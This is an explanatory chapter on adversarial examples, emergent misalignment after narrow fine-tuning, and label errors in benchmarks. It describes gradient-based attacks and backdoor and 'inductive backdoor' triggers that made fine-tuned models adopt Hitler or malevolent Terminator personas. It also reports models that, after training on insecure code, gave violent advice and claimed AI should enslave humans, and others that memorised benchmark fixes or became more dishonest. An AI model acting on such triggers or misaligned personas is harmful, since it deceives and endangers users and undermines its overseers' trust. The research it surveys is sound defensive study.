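An attacker who never changes the training data can still look for weaknesses in the finished classifier, but can't plant a trigger. One weakness is that many small effects can add up.

Suppose a classifier reads a colour photograph as 3,000 numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), about as many as a CIFAR-10 picture contains. It multiplies each number by a weight, which is either 0.02 or −0.02, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "dog" and a total below zero means "cat". The attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every number that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.0002 to the score, and together they add

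3,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.6

A cat that scored −0.4 now scores 0.2, so the classifier calls it a dog. No single change is visible, because 0.01 is less than three steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.01. A classifier can therefore handle random changes well and still be fooled by someone who knows its weights.

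The altered cat is an adversarial example. To fool a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction to change each number. The gradient changes as the input changes, so the usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps. It also keeps the total change within a fixed limit.

The calculation explains how invisible changes add up, but not why a network would rely on thousands of faint signals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced this reliance to the training examples.

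### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then altered each training picture slightly so that the network would put it in a different category, and labelled the picture with that category. A picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "dog". On average, each number encoding a picture changed by at most about 0.01. Finally, they trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

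They chose the new categories in two ways. In the first, they picked each one at random, which on CIFAR-10 gave the original category about a tenth of the time. In the second, they always used the next category on the list, so every label was wrong. They repeated both on a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-category ImageNet |
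|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new category picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, always the next category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. Every training picture labelled "dog" showed a deer, so a network that had learned the visible shapes would have labelled the deer in the test "dogs" and scored close to zero, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The network must have learned mainly from the alterations, and the patterns it learned from them must also occur in ordinary pictures of dogs.

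Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful non-robust features. A feature *f* turns a picture *x* into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if the average of *y·f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. For example, if the sum of 3,000 faint signals has an average of 0.4 and the attack lowers it to −0.2, the sum is useful but not robust. A single strong signal with a weight of 1 and the same average would fall only to 0.39. Ordinary training rewards both equally because it ignores what people can see and what an attacker can change.

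In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was right 48.2 per cent of the time under a weak attack, compared with 4.5 per cent for one trained on the originals. Changing the examples alone made the network less vulnerable, although its accuracy without an attack fell from 95.3 to 85.4 per cent.

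Shared features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. The network designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by examples made for another network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extended the idea to medical pictures. People may be able to perceive these features to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's answer at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images.

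### The published replies

Altering a picture to make the network more likely to classify it as a dog might also slightly strengthen features that people can see. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a simple classifier restricted to robust features. After training on the version with random categories, it scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so visible features may account for part of that result. After training on the other version, it scored 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7 per cent from that version is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features.

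Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without altering any pictures. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training pictures that it still got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 49.7 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Wallace explains both results as distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. Even the wrong answers carry information about what the first network learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this explanation and argue that the second network picks up useful features from the first. For instance, if the first network labels a horse on a green background as a frog, the second learns to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which is often correct.

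But some adversarial examples teach a new network almost nothing. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed an attack that fools one network while ten others still classify the picture correctly. It fooled its target 98.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD, but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these pictures, the network trained on them classified 2.5 per cent of correctly labelled test pictures correctly, compared with 23.7 per cent for PGD in the same set-up.

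These weaknesses are quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues agree that they exist, and say they never claimed that useful features cause all adversarial examples. They argue that removing the quirks would still leave the useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit useful features from those that exploit quirks, and calls the quirk-based ones "adversarial bugs".

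Researchers still don't agree on why networks are so vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the cause is networks storing more features than they have neurons, which makes the features overlap. Slightly activating many overlapping features can then add up to a strong false signal, much like the pixel changes in the linear example. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could not control the overlap directly and had only indirect evidence that training against attacks reduced it.

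### Memorised label errors

Wrong labels can create adversarial examples even when the data contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 pictures that were either nearly all black or nearly all white, with 10 per cent of the labels flipped. A simple rule could have withstood changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. Once the network had memorised nearly all the labels, changes of 0.01 could reverse its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the errors.

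Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved a general version of this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020). Suppose that pictures fall into 100 equally common clusters, each containing a single category, and that 1 per cent of labels are wrong at random. The chance that a training example is mislabelled and belongs to a particular cluster is 0.01/100, or 0.0001. With 76,000 examples, the chance that a particular cluster contains no wrong label is about e^(−7.6), or 0.0005. The chance that at least one of the 100 clusters contains no wrong label is therefore at most 100 times that, or 5 per cent.

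A classifier that fits every training label gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled picture. An attacker can therefore fool it by changing a new picture into a mislabelled one from the same cluster, which is never farther away than the width of the cluster. At a noise rate of 10 per cent, about 7,600 training examples are enough for this to work on every new picture, even if the classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled pictures it memorised and its ordinary test error is close to zero. Adding more data, which normally makes random label errors less harmful, here gives the classifier more of them to memorise.

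The theorem matters in practice only if the clusters are narrow enough for the attacker's changes to go unnoticed. Experiments by Sanyal and colleagues support the mechanism. In a simple task based on two handwritten digits, label noise sharply increased the error under attack even when test error stayed near zero. Most of the successful adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training examples of the opposite category in the network's internal representation.

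Random labelling errors may overstate the harm that real mistakes do to robustness. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) found that human annotators' mistakes did less harm than uniform errors at the same rate. One possible reason is that people mostly mislabel pictures that are already close to a boundary, whereas uniform errors also affect pictures well inside a category. Sanyal and colleagues found that correcting the labels was not enough to make networks robust, and the pictures would still contain useful non-robust features.

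### Ignoring a change that matters

A classifier can also fail by giving the same answer when the right answer has changed. If someone deletes "not" from "you are not an idiot", the newspaper's filter still counts one insult. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such inputs invariance adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They found that defences against ordinary attacks can make this failure more common.

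Researchers altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels. An ordinary network's labels matched people's new labels 80 per cent of the time. The labels from the three networks most resistant to attacks that change a few pixels matched 27 to 47 per cent of the time.

One network was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87 per cent of the test digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. One of the researchers changed 50 digits by hand within that limit, and for 88 per cent of them, at least 70 per cent of the people shown the digit agreed on a new label. The network agreed with people on only 12 per cent of the 50. The proof was correct, but treating it as a guarantee of right answers wrongly assumes that changes of this size never turn one digit into another.

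Lowering the limit does not fully solve this, because even networks trained to resist changes smaller than 0.1 were worse than an undefended one at noticing when a digit had changed. The distance between two pictures is also a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. Painting over a small bird in a photograph can change it by the same distance as adding faint random speckles all over it. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that always matches people's judgement is as hard as solving the original classification task.

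This failure is possible because the training data contain shortcuts that are too robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small alterations to the image barely change it. Slightly rotating and shifting the training digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

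### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Instead of minimising the loss on each example as it stands, it minimises the loss after the worst permitted change:

min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>δ</sub> *L*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *L* is the loss, E is the average over examples, and δ is any change within the limit. The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is the builder's. In practice, throughout training, a program repeatedly attacks the current network with a few steps of PGD, then adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the altered pictures their original labels.

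Adversarial training favours a few strong signals over many faint ones, as the linear classifier shows. Changing every number in the input by up to ε can lower the score for the correct answer by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.6 for 3,000 weights of 0.02 but only 0.01 for a single weight of 1.

The faint signals were useful, however, so giving them up lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 70.9 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.3 to 90.8 per cent. When Sanyal and colleagues trained against changes twice as large, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 81.6 per cent.

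Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from examples that the network no longer memorises. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15 per cent of the MNIST training digits random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network failed to fit the labels of 997 training digits, 994 of which had been randomly labelled. It still fitted most of the wrong labels, because there must have been about 8,100 among the 60,000 digits. An adversarially trained network also tends not to fit rare but correctly labelled pictures, such as an unusual kind of cat, and then gets similar test pictures wrong. Sanyal and colleagues argue that this loss of accuracy may not be inevitable, because people recognise objects both accurately and robustly.

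*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended networks with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The defended networks were less accurate on ordinary inputs by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Only about half of the comparisons used exactly the same design, and in those the average loss was 4 to 14 points.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison gets 75.28 per cent of pictures right under attacks that change each number by up to 8/255 (about 0.03). It gets 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures right, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary network. The comparison includes only networks published up to 2024, and the record holder is not entirely clear, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a different network first in the same public ranking, RobustBench.

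### Declining to answer

A classifier can also decline to answer when it is unsure and pass the input to a person. Chow's rule, due to the computer scientist C. K. Chow, sets the threshold. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs *c*. If the most likely category has probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The classifier should therefore answer only if

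*p* ≥ 1 − *c*

If a moderator's time costs the newspaper a fifth as much as a wrong decision, the confidence threshold for the filter to decide alone is 0.8. The filter can block a death threat that it rates 99 per cent likely to be abusive. If it rates "you muppet" 60 per cent likely to be abusive, it should refer the comment to a moderator, because deciding alone has an expected cost of 0.4 times that of a wrong decision, while referring it costs 0.2 times as much.

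This works only if the probabilities are accurate. A filter trained on majority labels may give "you muppet" a probability close to 1 and never refer it, so soft labels are useful here even when they don't improve accuracy. When some mistakes are worse than others, the builders compare expected losses directly. For the scan with a 30 per cent chance of showing a tumour, flagging it had the lower expected loss, 0.7. A second opinion is the best choice if the loss from asking for one is below that.

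Chow's rule is much weaker against inputs chosen to get past it. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is its score. The altered cat with a score of 0.2 gets 55 per cent, so a threshold of 80 per cent would reject it. But if the attacker changes each number by 0.03 instead of 0.01, the cat's original score rises by 1.8, to 1.4, and the probability of "dog" is just over 80 per cent. PGD already raises the wrong category's probability, because that is the same as lowering the loss for that category.

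An ambiguous comment contains evidence for both answers, and a well-trained filter can recognise this from similar comments that divided annotators. An adversarial example can contain strong evidence for the wrong answer, in the form of features that were reliable during training, so the classifier is confident for the same reason it is confident about ordinary pictures. Builders who rely on a classifier to abstain when its confidence is low therefore need to test it against attackers who know the confidence threshold and try to exceed it. Attackers might also make many harmless comments look uncertain, so that moderators can't keep up.

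### Images that fool models which also read text

Adversarial examples also include unaltered inputs that someone selects because a model gets them wrong. Researchers developed the SpuriVerse questions, for example, from GPT-4o's mistakes. The questions also misled other models that take both images and text, much as altered pictures often fool more than one classifier. Smaller models tested in 2026 still relied on backgrounds.

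People can see backgrounds, so these results are only indirect evidence about invisible changes to pixels. *Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for a link between the two by examining whether non-robust features can mislead standard image models even when nobody has altered the picture. If a model answers in text, an attacker who has its parameters can also use the same gradient steps to search for an image that makes a particular sentence more likely.

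## Broad behaviour learned from narrow fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a small set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the response the builders want. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable.

The examples often cover a single subject, so they don't show how far the lesson extends. If every prompt asks for computer code and every response contains a security flaw, the rules "write flawed code" and "harm the person asking" both fit. The two rules differ only on questions unrelated to code, and the training set contains none. The photographs of cows on grass also lacked examples that would distinguish two rules, but a language model answers questions on every subject, so a rule that is too broad can affect answers that nobody thought to check.

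### Insecure code and unrelated questions

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is a *Nature* article that extends work first released in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment to warn the user. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also responded to harmless questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, by giving violent or illegal advice, praising Nazi ideology and claiming that AI should enslave humans.

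On eight such questions, 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, which here means that another model judged them harmful. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate rose to about 50 per cent with GPT-4.1 and was lower with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, also showed the effect. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

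They also trained models on three comparison sets: secure code, responses that complied with harmful requests, and the same insecure code with prompts that asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None of these produced similar misalignment. The third set is the most informative because only its prompts differed from the original insecure-code set. The second helps to rule out a simple loss of safety training as the explanation. Models trained on it complied with harmful requests without becoming generally hostile, whereas models trained on the original insecure-code set usually still refused such requests.

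The examples don't have to contain code. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then removed the instruction from the 14,927 resulting examples, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911, and fine-tuned a model on them. The new model gave misaligned answers mostly when questions had the same format as the training prompts. Asking for answers in the form of Python code also raised the rate of misaligned answers in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. These models had learned a rule between the narrow one and the broad one, and testing them only with ordinary questions would have understated their misalignment.

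### Archaic bird names and the year 1984

The broad rule need not be harmful. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for a bird species and the model gave a name that was used in the nineteenth century but is now obsolete. The model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century. It listed the telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

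Other datasets in the same work left similar gaps:

| Fine-tuning examples | A narrow rule that fits | What the model did elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Archaic names of birds | Use old names for birds | Answered as if in the nineteenth century |
| German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia | Use German names for these cities | Answered as if in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s |
| Israeli dishes | Name Israeli dishes when asked for food | Took Israel's side on political questions |
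| 90 facts that match Hitler's life, such as liking Wagner | Give these personal details | Adopted a Hitler persona |

Each of the 90 facts about Hitler is harmless and true of many people, so checking examples one at a time would give no reason to remove any of them. The researchers then put these facts in a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary helpful examples, which made up 97 per cent of the data. The model trained on this mix adopted the Hitler persona only when a prompt used that format.

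The format is a backdoor trigger of the usual kind, because it appears in the training data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues also produced what they call inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator, the robot that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays as a protector in *Terminator 2* and later films. In the first film, set in 1984, he plays a killer. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the fine-tuned model adopted malevolent goals, the opposite of those in its examples. The examples fit both "pursue good goals" and "be the Terminator", and the model had learned from earlier training what the Terminator does in 1984.

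In another experiment, the triggers were strings of digits with a president's number hidden at a fixed position, and the model had to act as that president. In some training runs, but not others, the model extended the pattern to presidents whose triggers were missing from the data. In the successful runs, accuracy on those presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss showed no matching change, so someone watching only the loss would not have noticed the model learning the rule.

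### Why the broad rule wins

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird-name result with Bayes' rule, which can be written as

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

The last term is the prior, or how plausible the rule was before the examples. A modern assistant would almost never give 208 archaic names in a row, so the examples rule it out. That leaves a general nineteenth-century persona and an assistant that is modern except when someone asks about birds. The examples are equally probable under both, so only the prior can separate them.

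Suppose the general persona starts out 1,000 times as plausible as the exception. It is still 1,000 times as plausible after 208 bird names, or after 208,000, because the names are equally probable under both. Now suppose the builders add two modern answers on other subjects, each 100 times as probable under the exception as under the persona. Like the cow on sand, these answers help distinguish between the two explanations. Together they reduce the ratio by a factor of 10,000, which makes the exception ten times as plausible as the persona.

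The prior might favour the persona because GPT-4.1 had read many nineteenth-century texts but presumably nothing by a speaker who was Victorian only about birds. This is simplicity bias, with simplicity measured by how much of a rule the model has already learned. The researchers call this explanation speculative and note that explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it. They cite a test of the general idea that used harmful medical advice. A model that gave bad advice only on medicine needed larger parameter changes than a broadly misaligned one to fit the examples equally well.

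Later work supports this account. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Soligo and others in which different harmful datasets led models to a similar internal representation of general misalignment. The general solution had a lower loss and was more stable than the narrow one. Reddy and colleagues looked for the link between insecure code and broader misalignment in the training examples themselves. They calculated the gradient for each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code, which gives the parameter change that training on that example would cause, and compared it with the gradients of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A random insecure example matched the harmful answers more closely than a random secure one 60 per cent of the time in a Qwen model and 87 per cent of the time in a Mistral model, where chance is 50 per cent.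 However, training on insecure code had already made these models misaligned, so the link may partly be a result of that training.

A second explanation is that the model picks up on the intention the examples suggest. Someone who slips a flaw into code without mentioning it appears to mean harm, unlike someone who writes the same code for a class. Betley, Warncke and colleagues proposed this explanation after the teaching comparison, which it fits well. It fits less well with a dataset that Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*. The responses in that dataset only expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on them, but not after training on popular tastes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still perceives some malice in the odd answers. That may be so, but the explanation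 is hard to refute if even unusual tastes in music can count as signs of malice.

For *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) took chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models either on the answer with the most votes or on the one readers had voted down most. The unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but the popular ones caused some too. This raises a similar difficulty, since bad intentions can hardly explain the effect of the popular answers.

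The third explanation relies more on the training process. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow examples fell. They then tried different schedules for the size of the training steps, but none produced a model that fitted the examples equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. One would also expect this if the broad solution is the easier one, although a search over such schedules covers only a few of the possible solutions.

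Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that the misalignment comes mainly from training too long. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code at regular points during fine-tuning. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task at the last point before a statistically significant difference in alignment appeared. In five of those runs, stopping there would have kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Some misalignment may already have been present by then, because a real difference can be too small to reach statistical significance. Betley, Warncke and colleagues are more doubtful about stopping early, because their Qwen model was still getting better at the task after its misalignment had begun to grow.

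*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes a related view, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. This is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's data, in which the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment. But Betley, Warncke and colleagues also got misaligned answers from a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had never had safety training. That model answered every question with code, so they had to pose their questions as part of a programming task, where it is sometimes unclear whether an answer is hostile or just more insecure code.

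The three explanations are largely compatible. The intention the examples suggest could determine which personas fit them, the prior could favour a persona over an exception, and the length of training could determine how completely the model adopts that persona. No experiment has yet measured how much each contributes.

### Different questions, models and judges

The 20 per cent rate depends heavily on the questions. The original researchers picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein found a rate of only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found large differences between questions, with average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100. They could predict 20 to 50 per cent of this variation from the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning, so part of the pattern existed before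 the model was trained on the bad examples.

Results differ between models as well. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result, then trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs. However, Betley, Warncke and colleagues cite work in which bad medical, financial and sporting advice misaligned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, at rates of up to 40 per cent. Insecure code may simply be a weak dataset for misaligning smaller models.

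Even for one model, the effect of fine-tuning can depend on how much pretraining came before it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the phenomenon is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage misaligned the model. About 40 safe examples then seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign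 the model again.

This is a serious problem for claims that a few good examples repair a misaligned model. It is less of a problem for emergent misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Their evidence on length comes mainly from one dataset and one model, but it shows that a comparison between good and bad examples needs to match them in every other respect, since the model may respond to any difference.

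Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, controlled for more of these problems. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and, for 12 of the datasets, also trained on harmless answers to the same prompts. Their test has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out items on the fine-tuning topic and tracked whether the model had merely become less capable. Models trained on the harmless answers showed almost no misalignment, which is good evidence that the content of the responses matters.

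But models with the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways, so two studies that both report 20 per cent may have found different problems. Domingues and colleagues also cite a study in which the rate changed substantially when the same answers were rescored with other judges or thresholds. In their own experiments, they trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their results cannot show how much of the differences is due to chance.

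### Stating the reason for a bad example

The same code is harmless when a student asks for it, which suggests that developers might prevent the broad lesson by changing the prompts and leaving the responses alone. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt, fine-tuned the model as usual, and removed the instruction before testing. Misalignment fell sharply in models trained on insecure code, on the odd tastes, and on answers that cheat on tasks, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20 per cent to 3 per cent.

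An instruction that described the code as often containing a subtle error also worked, but a similar one that mentioned code and not errors did not. Tan and colleagues reason that the instruction makes the bad response less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. If a model gives a flawed response a probability of 1 per cent, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6. If the instruction raises that probability to 50 per cent, the loss is 0.7 before training begins.

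The method can separate two habits that always occur together in training. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the technique also reduced sycophancy and reliance on shortcuts. The instructions that most reliably produced the unwanted behaviour before training tended to work best.

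Some of the misalignment remains hidden, however. When Tan and colleagues tested an inoculated model with the instruction "You write insecure code", which they had never used in its training, broad misalignment returned. Models trained on insecure code for teaching behaved similarly, so the teaching examples in the original experiment were not as harmless as they had seemed.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same weakness in two other remedies: mixing in good examples and training on good examples afterwards. All three remedies often reduced misalignment to zero on standard questions, but it reappeared when the prompt contained cues that resembled the bad examples. Even then, it was less frequent than in untreated models. The Bayesian account predicts this, because good examples on other subjects are evidence against the broad persona but not against one that appears only in the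 context of the bad examples. The experiments were small and artificial, though real training data also dilute a few bad examples with many good ones.

Another limitation of inoculation is that someone has to name the unwanted behaviour before training. A builder who sees a list of old bird names would need to think of writing "you live in the nineteenth century". Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people can do this. They used language models to find 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. In 63 per cent of trials, machine-learning researchers who examined 64 datasets correctly picked out a behaviour that the data caused. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and a leading language model scored 86 per cent.

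Ye and colleagues searched for surprising datasets, so the size of their collection does not show how often ordinary data have such effects. They do mention one commercial case, in which Anthropic traced an increase in dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to training data meant to teach business skills. Anthropic found the problem only after releasing the model.

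## Finding and correcting mislabelled examples

Even the test sets that researchers use to compare models contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten well-known test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid crowd workers checked each one, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a sample. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, 51 per cent of the checked labels were errors, as were at least 3.3 per cent of all labels.

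| Test set | Suspicions confirmed | Labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 26% | 5.85% |
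| QuickDraw (sketches) | 75% | 10.12% |

These figures leave out errors that the algorithm missed. Experts reviewed about 2,000 ImageNet pictures and found errors in 41 per cent of those the algorithm had flagged and 16 per cent of the rest, which puts the overall rate closer to 20 per cent. But about half of those errors are pictures that fit two categories, so the original label is incomplete rather than false.

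When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed. On the mislabelled pictures alone, however, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some reversal was inevitable, because a model that predicts the wrong label for a picture can't also predict the right one. The researchers had also used a related network, ResNet-50, to choose both the suspicious pictures and the replacement labels, which probably favoured ResNet-18. Still, the larger networks had learned to predict annotators' mistakes on pictures they had not trained on, so the mistakes must follow a pattern. The researchers estimate that ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 overall if about 9 per cent of the test pictures had correctable errors, instead of 2.9 per cent.

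### Faulty tests and answer keys

Many newer benchmarks score a model's work with a reference answer or a program instead of a label. Mistakes in these answers and programs mislead people who compare models, but they affect what a model learns only if developers also use the benchmark for training.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems with tests that a correct solution should pass. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the task had left open, such as a function name that was not in the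 description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task had not specified.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16 per cent of the 500. Looking only at failures also reveals tests that reject good work but misses those that accept bad work. A later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case it seemed to have memorised details of the original fix. A pass on a faulty test can therefore be a warning sign, as can agreement with a wrong label in ImageNet.

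FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked, also contained many errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the research organisation corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, which together make up 42 per cent of the problems.

Such faults matter more as models improve. If the tests for a tenth of a benchmark's problems reject every correct solution, they account for about an eighth of the failures of a model that passes 20 per cent of the problems, and half of the failures of one that passes 80 per cent.

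### Confident learning, step by step

The study of ten test sets used an algorithm called confident learning. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) developed it from several earlier methods. The algorithm compares each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that example. To get these predictions, the builders divide the dataset into, say, four parts, train a model on three and apply it to the fourth. They repeat this with each of the other parts held out.

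Suppose the newspaper does this with ten comments:

| Recorded label | Predicted probability of "abusive" | Threshold for this label |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Abusive | 0.10, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.60 |

The threshold for a category is the average probability that the model gives that category across the examples labelled with it. The threshold is 0.60 for "abusive", averaged over four comments, and 0.75 for "acceptable", averaged over six.

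Next, the method assigns each comment to a category whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches both thresholds, the higher probability decides. This gives the following counts:

| Recorded label | Probably acceptable | Probably abusive | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Abusive | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The suspects are the "acceptable" comment at 0.80 and the "abusive" one at 0.10. The comment at 0.30 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the counts. To estimate the total number of errors, the method scales each row of counts to add up to the number of comments with that label. The first row becomes 4.8 and 1.2, and the estimate is 2.2 errors among the ten labels. The builders can then remove the suspects and train a new model on the rest, giving more weight to categories that have lost more examples.

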